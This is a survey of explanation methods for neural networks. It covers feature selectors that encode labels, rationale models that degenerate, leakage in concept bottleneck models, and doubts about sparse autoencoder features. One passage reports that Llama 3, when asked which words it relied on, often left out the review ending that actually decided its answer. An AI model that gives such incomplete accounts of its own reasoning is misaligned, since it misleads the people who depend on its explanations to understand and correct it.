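A jointly trained predictor does as well without c as with it, because the choice between a and b reveals c. EVAL-X detects part of the problem. Given only that a is 1, it assigns the answer 1 a probability of 70% instead of 90%. But if the explanation may contain only one feature, the encoding rule still gets the best score, so a researcher who optimised for EVAL-X would choose it.

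REAL-X does this when it can select too few features. Puli and colleagues assembled images from photographs of cats and dogs, in which a colour patch determined which of two animals gave the image its label. REAL-X could select one of four patches, and on every image its selection matched an encoding rule that shows the relevant animal but not the colour. In a simulated dataset with a one-feature limit, it matched the same kind of rule on at least 80% of inputs. Its perfect record with the switches above therefore depended on being able to select several features.

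Puli and colleagues' remedy, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α E[ I(E_v; Y | x_v = a) ]

The penalty is the extra information that the choice of features gives about the answer once their values are known. In the three-bit example, the encoding rule's penalty is 0.10 nats. The researchers used a weight of α = 20, which lowers the rule's score to about −2.5, below all the others in the table. They proved that, for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough α gives the non-encoding one the higher score.

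STRIPE-X ranks always showing c above showing the bit that the answer usually matches, even though always showing c doesn't help a reader predict the answer. It would do the same for an explanation that always showed an irrelevant feature. An explanation without encoding conveys only the information in the values it shows, and those values may carry no information about the answer.

Both scores also rely on learned models, which can be wrong. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which an evaluator wrongly treats one noise feature as a sure sign of the answer 1 and another as a sure sign of 0. An explainer with access to the answer can then select the noise feature that the evaluator links to that answer and get a perfect EVAL-X score.

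The researchers also applied their score to the language model Llama 3. They gave it reviews that described somebody's day with one adjective and a film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked for the sentiment towards the film and all the words Llama 3 had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending that determined which one applied. In one review, changing the ending switched the listed word from "hollow" to "resplendent", so the ending affected the explanation without appearing in it.

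### Informative features and features the model used

Puli and colleagues distinguish between explaining data and explaining a model. The methods are the same, but the target Y comes from the real labels when the aim is to explain data, and from the model's outputs when the aim is to explain a model. Jethani and colleagues trained their explainers on labels, so their results concern which pixels predict a digit and do not show which pixels a particular digit classifier uses.

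Using the model's outputs would still not show whether an explanation is faithful. In the earlier example, the model has two identical input bits and reads only X₁. An explainer that always selects X₂ is not encoding, because its choice never varies. X₂ also predicts the output perfectly, so the explanation gets the highest possible score from both EVAL-X and STRIPE-X. Neither test can detect that the model ignores X₂, because neither intervenes on the model. Puli and colleagues noted in 2024 that faithfulness had no formal definition, and they did not claim that their score measured it.

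L2X's post-hoc accuracy would reveal this mistake. If a tester keeps X₂ and sets X₁ to zero, the model always outputs 0, so it disagrees with its original output half the time. But a selector that can predict the model's output can still score well by picking words that match that output.

Results from a later explainer, AIM, show how easily that can happen. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*. AIM trains a selector and predictor jointly on L2X's bound, but adds a third network that weights each word for each possible verdict, and uses these weights to choose which words to show. Given ten of AIM's words, a film-review classifier repeated its verdict on the full review 99.6% of the time, compared with 84.8% for L2X. Vo and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it is fidelity in the sense used here.

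AIM can also select words for a verdict that the classifier did not give. When it chose ten words for a negative verdict, the classifier gave that verdict on 98.1% of all test reviews, and when it chose ten for a positive verdict, the classifier gave that one on 99.0%. At least 97% of reviews must therefore contain both ten words that produce a negative verdict and ten that produce a positive one, with almost no overlap between the two sets on average. Vo and colleagues present this as useful because it shows which words favour each side. But it also means that a selector given the verdict can get nearly perfect agreement even if its words did not decide the classifier's response to the full review.

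Blanking out most of a review also creates an input unlike any the classifier saw in training. *Rethinking explanation evaluation under the retraining scheme* (2026) describes this shift as a major concern for tests that alter inputs. Retraining a model on the altered inputs, as the removal test ROAR does, avoids the shift but lets the new model learn how the selection encodes the answer. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that most feature-attribution methods offer little guarantee of reflecting how the model makes its predictions.

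L2X's synthetic datasets provide the best evidence in this group that a selector can find the features a model used. The features in these datasets were independent, so no irrelevant feature could replace a relevant one, and a network with a low error rate must have used the relevant ones. Words in a review and pixels in an image are not independent, so a selector may pick a duplicate of the feature the network used.

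## Rationale extraction by maximum mutual information

L2X explains a classifier that already exists, so it may select a duplicate of the feature that the classifier used. Rationale extraction instead builds the explanation into the classifier. The network that makes the prediction receives only the selected words, called the rationale. Training also maximizes mutual information, but between the rationale Z and the correct label Y.

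### An extractor and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design for text. An extractor reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. The program draws a selection from these probabilities, and a predictor estimates the label from the selected words. The training data contain no examples of good rationales. Both networks learn by minimising

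‖ŷ − y‖² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

where y is the true rating and ŷ the predicted one. The λ₁ term keeps rationales short, and the λ₂ term favours phrases over scattered words. A review of 145 words, the average length in their data, has about 4 × 10⁴³ possible selections. The program therefore samples a few for each review and makes those with a lower cost more likely.

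Minimising squared error, as Lei and colleagues did, is equivalent to maximising Barber and Agakov's bound with a Gaussian predictor of fixed variance, though they did not mention mutual information. Later models mostly predict categories and train on the same bound as L2X, with the correct label in place of a classifier's output. Researchers call maximising I(Z;Y) the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, note that training reaches the maximum only if both networks are flexible enough and the extractor finds the global optimum.

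The main test used beer reviews, whose writers had rated each beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste, as well as the beer overall. In 994 of the reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence described. When Lei and colleagues trained the model on one aspect at a time, 96% of the words it selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance, and the figures for smell and palate were 95% and 80%. A model that chose words by attention weights scored 81%, 88% and 65%.

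### What the design guarantees

The predictor cannot use a word it never received. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, call this "certification of exclusion" and describe it as a guarantee that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction. That is true of the predictor, but the extractor receives the full text, so changing an unselected word can change the selection and therefore the output, as "Iran" did in Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example. The design therefore guarantees which text the predictor received but does not explain why the extractor selected it, and the predictor may itself be an opaque network.

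### Degeneration

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a rationale that consists of the first word of a text when the label is 0 and the last word when it is 1. The predictor can read the label from the word's position, so the rationale is as short and informative as possible but explains nothing. The paper calls this failure degeneration. L2X's single pixel encodes the label in the same way.

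To make predictions more accurate, they gave the extractor a hint, the label that a separate classifier predicted from the whole text. This helps the extractor look for relevant evidence but also makes the label easier to encode, which can make degeneration worse. The models selected about eight words from passages describing a beer's appearance, and a further network tried to predict the label from the words left over:

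| Model | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| With the hint | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| With the hint and an adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A classifier that read the whole passage scored 87.1%. The model with the hint nearly matched that accuracy, but the words it left out were more informative than the words that random selection left out. For a review that compared a beer to swamp water, the model with the hint selected a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no".

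The adversary in the last row is Yu and colleagues' repair. It is a third network, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words while the extractor tries to make it fail. If L_p is the predictor's loss and L_c the adversary's, the extractor pays an extra penalty proportional to

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

The penalty is zero only when the adversary's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least the margin h. A rationale made of punctuation leaves the real evidence in the unselected words, where the adversary can use it, and so incurs the penalty. With this change, the model selected "cloudy", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from the swamp-water review. People who saw only the unselected words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% under the original design, where chance is 50%.

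Degeneration can also arise without a hint. Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, used a fact-checking task in which each input contains a claim and a document that supports or refutes it. A model trained on the documents alone reached only 53% validation accuracy, so a predictor needs the claim as well. Holvoet then penalised the extractor for selecting any of the claim. The best models selected none of it but still reached 82% accuracy, while a separate predictor trained on full inputs scored 49% on the same rationales. In one correct prediction, the rationale was little more than the words "papua", "indonesia" and "guinea", several of them repeated, and Holvoet could not decipher the code the models were using.

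The failure can also arise in training without this penalty. Depending on the random seed, the models selected between 2% and 94% of the claim. Some that selected only 2% to 4% still reached 85% or 86% accuracy on validation data. The effect was much weaker on a harder reading-comprehension task, where the best model that selected none of the question or the proposed answer reached 60% accuracy on validation and 64% on test data.

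Holvoet's remedy penalises differences between the predictor's outputs and those of a fixed predictor that did not train with the extractor. When the models could select 10% of the input, the penalty reduced the average accuracy gap between the two predictors from 21 percentage points to 8. Some of this improvement is built in, because the penalty and the gap measure much the same disagreement.

Another way to expose a code is to attack the predictor. Suppose the extractor selects a full stop from positive reviews, and the predictor learns to treat full stops as positive. Full stops are equally common in negative reviews, so the extractor has created a correlation that was absent from the data. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) trains a second extractor, the attacker, to find selections from negative reviews that the predictor will classify as positive. If a full stop works,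 the predictor has learned a meaningless pattern. The paper proves that a sufficiently flexible attacker can always find such a selection when the pattern carries no information about the label.

### Spurious rationales

A rationale can also consist of meaningful words that are the wrong evidence. Beers that taste good usually smell good too, so comments about taste help predict a rating for smell. In Lei and colleagues' data, the ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. They worried that this would confuse the model, so they trained it on reviews in which the other ratings were poor predictors of the one in question. Their high precision therefore partly reflects the choice of data. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50% after this filtering.

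*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) explains the correlation by a common cause, such as the brand's reputation. A reputable brand tends to produce beers that both taste and smell good, but only the comments about smell determine the smell label. As an illustration, suppose that half the beers come from reputable brands. Comments on smell and taste are each positive with 90% probability for those brands and 10% for the others, independently once the brand is known. The label simply records whether the smell comment is positive:

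| Rationale | Information about the label | Information the other comment adds | Chance of a positive label after a positive comment: reputable brand, other brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell comment | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100%, 100% |
| Taste comment | 0.32 bits | 0.68 bits | 90%, 10% |

The smell comment has the higher mutual information with the label, so the MMI criterion picks the right rationale here if training finds the global optimum. By the data-processing inequality, the taste comment cannot have higher mutual information with the label than the smell comment if it relates to the label only through the smell comment. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* attributes the difficulty to training, where such correlations can produce many local optima. If the extractor starts by selecting taste comments, the predictor learns to use them and may at first do worse with smell comments.

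Real data may not follow this causal pattern. The same reviewer wrote the comments on a beer and rated it, so their general enthusiasm could influence every comment and rating. If a review barely mentions smell, the comments on taste may be the best evidence of the smell rating. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that in RAVDESS, a dataset of emotional expressions, superficial visual features carried about as much information about the label as the expressions themselves.

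The failure also occurs with images. Liu and colleagues trained a standard MMI model to distinguish water birds from land birds. In one example, the model selected a small part of the bird and a large area of water, then classified the picture as showing a water bird.

### Invariance, causal separation and noise

One fix is to use data from different environments, meaning groups across which the spurious correlation varies. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) suggests using beer brands as the environments. The method looks for an informative rationale whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. In the example above, a positive smell comment means a positive label for every brand, but the meaning of a positive taste comment depends on the brand, so the method excludes the taste comment. The method needs environment labels, and it can't detect a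 spurious correlation that is equally strong in every environment.

A criterion based on causal separation does not require environments. In causal graphs, one variable d-separates two others if it blocks every path by which they could be related. The smell comment d-separates the taste comment from the label, so the taste comment adds no information about the label once the smell comment is known, whereas the smell comment adds 0.68 bits when the taste comment is known. An extractor can therefore look for a rationale that makes the rest of the text uninformative about the label. If taste and smell always agreed, neither comment would add information once the other was known, and the criterion could not distinguish between them. The two identical input bits discussed earlier have the same problem.

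Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024 to treat non-causal features as noise. The same example shows why this can work. Deleting the taste comment, like deleting random words, leaves the full bit of information about the label in the remaining text, while deleting the smell comment leaves only 0.32 bits. An objective that rewards the extractor for how much its deletions change the prediction therefore gives it no reward for deleting the taste comment.

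Results for the invariance method have been mixed. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of selected words that people had marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the model selected). In figures that Liu and colleagues collected from earlier work, invariant rationalisation raised F1 from 25.2 to 36.7 for beer appearance, but only from 32.0 to 33.2 for aroma.

### Replacing mutual information with a norm

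Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper makes a different objection to mutual information, that it gives diminishing returns. If a review says "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to predict a positive label. Once the extractor has found one half, it gains little from finding the other. For two pieces of evidence R₁ and R₂,

I(Y;R₁,R₂) = I(Y;R₁) + I(Y;R₂|R₁)

and the last term is often smaller than I(Y;R₂). If two phrases each indicate the right label 90% of the time, with independent errors, the first provides 0.53 bits and the second adds only 0.21. The argument applies to redundant evidence. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the second piece can also be worth more once the first is known, as with the two XOR bits.

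To measure the effect, they took the words that people had marked in reviews of beer aroma and replaced some of them with random words from the same review. The loss of a trained predictor fell as the share of marked words rose, but more slowly above about 60%. The norm (length) of the predictor's internal vector instead grew faster as the rationale became more complete.

Their method, N2R ("norm to rationale"), trains the extractor to make this vector long. The predictor still learns to predict the label, but the extractor now minimises

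−log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂

where Enc(Z) is the vector that the predictor computes from the rationale just before its output layer. The reasoning is that a trained network's weight matrices respond strongly in only some directions. An input with features that the network has learned should match those directions and produce a long vector, while an unfamiliar input should produce a short one. In their smallest example, the weight matrix has rows (1,1,1), (0,1,1), (0,0,1) and (0,0,0). The input (1,0,0,0) produces a vector of length √3, and (0,0,0,1) produces zero. They also show that the norm rises in proportion to the amount of real evidence if every useful dimension contributes equally, which they concede may not hold in practice.

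They tested N2R on two sets of beer reviews and two of hotel reviews, using recurrent networks called GRUs. The scores are F1 against human-marked words, averaged over five runs for the rationale methods. A2I is an MMI method that uses attacks to detect spurious patterns:

| Method | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MMI | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
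| A2I | 67.1 | 67.6 | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| N2R | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| N2R and MMI combined | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |

N2R improved on A2I, the best earlier method, by 8.3%, 1.6%, 3.2% and 9.0% in relative terms. (The paper gives 5.1% for hotel service, but that figure uses the combined method's score.) The gain for beer aroma is about one point, less than the variation between runs. The combined method did best among the rationale methods on all four datasets, so mutual information remained useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that mutual information guides the extractor early in training, when the norm gives little direction, and that the norm does so later.

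The gains were larger when BERT, a pretrained language model, was both extractor and predictor. F1 for beer appearance was 49.9, compared with 39.0 for the best earlier method and 25.2 for standard MMI, although the figures for the earlier methods came from another paper. N2R also raised F1 from 35.0 to 49.1 on the bird photographs and, with a graph convolutional network, from 36.4 to 40.2 on a graph dataset.

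The norm also has weaknesses as a measure of what a network uses. The output layer may ignore some directions of the vector, so a word can lengthen the vector without affecting the prediction. A predictor that has learned to rely on taste comments may also produce a large norm for them, even when the label concerns smell.

The Llama rows refer to llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a general-purpose language model with eight billion parameters. Liu and colleagues either gave it two worked examples or fine-tuned it on the labels, without marked rationales. They describe N2R as better on two datasets and comparable on the other two, but on hotel service the fine-tuned Llama led by almost five points. Rationale length may explain part of the difference. N2R selected about 15% of each hotel review, while people had marked about 12% for service and 9% for cleanliness. Llama had no length target, and after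 fine-tuning it selected fewer irrelevant words but missed more of the marked ones. Llama also read the whole review before answering, so its rationales don't even guarantee that the prediction used only the selected words.

All these F1 scores measure plausibility, because they compare a rationale with what people consider good evidence. With BERT, standard MMI predicted beer appearance with 91.5% accuracy and N2R did so with 93.5%, but N2R's F1 was almost twice as high. Standard MMI's low F1 could reflect a code, a spurious correlation or real evidence that nobody had marked, and F1 can't distinguish these. The diminishing-returns argument also treats the human-marked words as the complete rationale, although a predictor that received only half of them may have needed no more.

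Holvoet makes the same distinction, measuring agreement with human-marked words separately from the accuracy gap between predictors. On average, the penalty for disagreement improved both measures. Among the most accurate models allowed to select 20% of the input, though, the one trained with the penalty had a smaller gap (1 percentage point instead of 7) but agreed less with the human annotators.

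## Concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders

A rationale shows which words a predictor received, but not what the predictor concluded from them. A concept bottleneck model makes these intermediate conclusions explicit. Given a photograph of an animal, a concept predictor first estimates the probability of each concept on a fixed list, such as "carnivore", "two-legged" or "claws". A label predictor then names the animal from these estimates alone. People choose the concepts and mark them in the training examples, so each estimate has an intended meaning before training starts. The name comes from a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues.

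Users can also intervene by correcting a concept. In an example from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, a model mislabels a cat as a Tyrannosaurus because it gives "two-legged" a probability of 0.9. When the user sets that probability to 0, the label changes to "cat".

"Hard" models pass only a yes or no for each concept to the label predictor, whereas "soft" models pass the probabilities. Soft models usually predict the label more accurately, partly because of leakage, which means that the probabilities can hold information unrelated to the concepts.

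### Information in the decimals

Suppose that half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and that the only concept is "long fur", which applies to 60% of each. The pictures are too blurred to show the length of the fur, but clear enough to tell the species. The best estimate for every picture is then 0.60, and knowing the true concept would not help anyone to tell cats from dogs. Now suppose that the concept predictor reports 0.62 for cats and 0.60 for dogs:

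| | 0.60 for every picture | 0.62 for cats, 0.60 for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the label | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Average concept loss | 0.6730 nats | 0.6734 nats |
| Lowest possible label loss | 0.693 nats | 0 nats |

The label predictor can now classify every picture correctly, while the concept estimates are almost as accurate as before. If the two networks train together on the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, leaking lowers the total unless λ is more than about 1,600. A user who reads "long fur: 0.62" would have no reason to suspect that the second decimal place encodes the species. Intervening to set the concept to 1 would also do damage, because it would erase the difference between 0.62 and 0.60. Rounding the estimate to one decimal place, or replacing it with a hard yes or no, would stop this particular leak.

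Joint training rewards leakage, as it rewarded L2X for encoding a digit in the position of one pixel. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage also occurs without this reward. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of MNIST digits, trained a concept predictor to detect fours and fives, and finally trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using the two concept probabilities. Neither concept applied to any of the digits, so the true concept values contained no information and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

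The reason is that a classifier's probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four", so it also reflects the input's position among the other digits. The output for "four" correlated at −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, and that component alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In a second experiment, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts and was positive when at least two of them applied. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model only two of the concepts. The true values of those two determine the label half the time and otherwise leave both labels equally likely, so they provide half a bit of information about it. A network trained on those true values had an AUC, a measure of classification quality, of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing. The jointly trained bottleneck model scored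 0.999 with the same two concepts, because its outputs also contained information about the third.

The researchers tried to fix this by adding a spare, unlabelled output to hold the missing concept, but it did not reliably do so. They also tested a method that removes correlations between concept representations. They could still predict each of three concepts from any of the representations, because uncorrelated variables can share a lot of information.

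Havasi and colleagues preferred to keep hard concepts and made two changes to make up for the lost accuracy. They added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns for itself. They also used a concept predictor that takes account of the concepts it has already predicted, so it can avoid giving an animal both fur and scales. They report that the side channel made hard models more accurate without harming concept predictions or interventions. The new concept predictor predicted concepts more accurately than soft models did, and its labels were more accurate after interventions.

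They also define a completeness score, the fraction of the available information about the label that the named concepts provide:

I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

For the task with a missing third concept, this is about one half. The side channel supplies the rest, and users can switch it off when they need an explanation that uses only named concepts. But hard concepts are not a complete safeguard. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about MNIST images than they expected.

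### Measuring and penalising leakage

Recent work measures leakage with mutual information. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two scores from earlier research. If c is the true value of a concept and ĉ the model's estimate, concept-task leakage is

max( 0, [ I(ĉ;Y) − I(c;Y) ] / H(Y) )

This is the information the estimate provides about the label beyond what the true concept provides, as a fraction of the label's entropy. In the long-fur example it equals 1, the maximum. Inter-concept leakage similarly measures how much more information two estimates share than the two true concepts do.

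*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four designs, from one training run each. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and probabilistic models also use richer representations. Energy-based models score how well concepts and labels fit together.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
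| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model scores best on leakage, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept estimates contain little extra information about the label because the prediction does not depend on them. Low leakage is therefore not evidence that the concepts explain the prediction.

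The scores can also miss leakage that involves two concepts together. Suppose that the second decimals of "fur" and "tail" match for cats and differ for dogs, but are otherwise random. As with the two XOR bits, neither estimate alone contains any information about the species, and the two estimates share no information with each other. Both scores are therefore zero, even though the species can be determined from the pair.

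Estimating information also introduces errors. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested another information-theoretic measure, mainly on synthetic data. It detected the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable.

If leakage is excess information, training could penalise it directly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) connects leakage to the information bottleneck and describes hard concepts as an ad hoc version of that bottleneck. A penalty on I(X;Ĉ), the information the concept estimates carry about the input, would penalise the difference between estimates of 0.62 and 0.60. But it would also penalise a model for reporting 0.95 when fur is clearly visible and 0.60 when the picture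 is blurred, though a user would want that information.

Removing leakage can also lower accuracy substantially. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model has to get some information from elsewhere. On a bird-classification task with only 22 concepts, a model designed for very little leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model, which passes 500 unnamed numbers to the label predictor alongside the concepts, reached 73.3%. Its concept predictions were about as good, with an average AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939 for the low-leakage model.

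The hybrid model needed an extra term in its training objective, which penalises wrong labels when all the concepts have their true values. Correcting the concepts of a large hybrid model improved its labels only when the model was trained with this term. With the term, the model also weighted the concepts much as the low-leakage model did. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of their five largest weights for each species. Two low-leakage models with different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid model without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the low-leakage model.

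Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the extra information stays separate from the part of the code that an intervention changes. This answers the objection that leakage always prevents useful corrections, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about explanation, because the hybrid model's advantage of 26 percentage points comes from numbers that nobody has named. Comparing the five largest weights also cannot show how much 500 smaller ones contribute together. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but points out that explanations from a model without leakage are also partial when concepts are missing.

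### Sparse autoencoders

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts and labelled examples, which nobody has for the inside of a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list, and people or language models name the items afterwards. It approximates an activation h as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary:

ĥ = b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is an entry in the dictionary, b is a constant vector, and zⱼ says how strongly the entry is active. The strengths are never negative and mostly zero. In the basic version, training minimises

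‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

where the second term keeps the strengths low and most of them at zero. The TopK version instead keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

As with other autoencoders, minimising the squared error maximises a lower bound on I(h;Z). The sparsity rule limits the code, and researchers hope it also makes the code readable. This hope rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than its activation has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. If so, a dictionary that reconstructs activations from a few directions might recover the features.

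However, the limit is on the number of active entries, not on bits. With 16,384 entries and 64 active at once, the choice of entries alone can carry about 600 bits, before counting their strengths. A code can therefore rebuild the activation well but still divide it up in the wrong way.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations built from known features. They generated 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 entries and the correct level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs tested explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and TopK recovered 43%.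 When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another design found only three of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

How much of an activation an SAE preserves therefore doesn't show whether its entries are the right ones. Preservation can also be measured in more than one way, because a small error may greatly affect later layers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, cites an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million entries. GPT-4's prediction error rose as much as if it had been trained with 90% less computing power.

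### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so researchers mostly use language models. One model reads texts in which an entry is active and writes a short description. Another then uses the description to guess which other texts, or which marked words, activate the entry. The accuracy of these guesses is the auto-interpretability score. It measures how well the description predicts when the entry is active, but doesn't test what the network uses the entry for.

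Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to networks that had learned little or nothing, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some networks still had their initial random weights. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without keeping the original word vectors. They trained SAEs on all these networks and scored 100 sampled entries from each SAE.

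In many settings, the random networks scored close to the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models and narrower for the largest. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to about chance.

A random network can produce describable entries because its input is already structured. Each word has its own vector, any given word is rare, and multiplying by random weights preserves this pattern. One entry from an untrained network responded to the string "trainers" regardless of its meaning. Its description began with "Nouns denoting people who train others", although the texts that activated it most included one about Asics running shoes.

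Heap and colleagues did find a difference not reflected in the scores. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas in random networks they still mostly responded to one or a few. Some entries from trained models were both broad and easy to describe. The researchers therefore claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs have learned something from training, not that they have learned nothing.

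Korznikov and colleagues reversed the test by keeping the language model trained and randomising parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the dictionary at its random starting values. In a looser version, they let each entry move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the looser version scored 0.87 for auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. It scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, for detecting concepts such as sentiment with single entries.

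The looser version is only partly random. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, up to 36% of an entry's squared length can lie in learned directions, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The variance explained was 85% for an ordinary SAE, 79% for the looser version and 58% for a completely fixed dictionary, so learning the dictionary does improve reconstruction. However, the auto-interpretability and detection scores are little evidence of whether the learned dictionary captures the model's own features.

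### A new seed, a new dictionary

If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, retraining it with a different random seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed and matched their entries one to one. They counted an entry as shared if its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The SAEs shared 42% of about 32,000 entries on Pythia 160M and 30% of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the entries in each SAE appeared in none of the others.

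The unshared entries had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other SAE had nothing similar. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap, larger dictionaries reduced it, and SAEs with the basic sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features.

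Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each dictionary entry reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most entries reappeared almost every time and the rest almost never did. This average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figure, because the study used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and matched entries using only the decoder.

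Removing stable entries damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly compensates for how rarely the unstable entries are active. The unstable entries also responded more to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable entries.

The unstable entries changed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same directions each time, much like the earlier example of a rotated code for size and brightness. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, in which SAEs found the right set of directions but not the individual features within it. A label on a single unstable entry may therefore describe an arbitrary choice of axes. The researchers also built a new SAE from entries that had reappeared across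 seeds, and it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

### Steering with entries, and replacing them with words

Defenders of SAEs can appeal to intervention experiments. To steer a model, a researcher raises or lowers the strength of an entry and runs the later layers on the altered activation. Espinosa Zarlenga cites Templeton (2024), whose team trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Arad and colleagues (2025) as evidence that steering can change a language model's behaviour in targeted ways. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing some entries changed some of a model's true-or-false answers, which also supports a causal role for those entries.

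These results are stronger evidence than a description score because they show that later layers respond to the entry's direction, though other directions might work too. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs by transferring the values of selected entries from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most levels of sparsity, while SAEs with fixed random dictionaries scored 0.57 to 0.62. SAEs whose entries had to stay near their random starting directions did as well as the ordinary ones, and reached 0.78 in one setting.

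This test also doesn't evaluate the labels, because a program chooses which entries to transfer by training on the task. EleutherAI tested the labels more directly by checking whether written descriptions could replace the encoder. A language model would read a text and the description of each entry, then decide which entries should be active and how strongly. If the descriptions were accurate and complete, the decoder could rebuild the activation from these answers, and the original model would behave almost as it did before.

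The SAE used on Gemma 2 9B has 131,000 entries, about 50 of which are active at a time. Llama 3.1 8B identified 42% of the active entries from the standard descriptions, and 58% when it also saw a score for how reliable each description was. Strongly active entries were easier to identify, and they matter most, so finding fewer than half of the active entries can be enough for coherent text.

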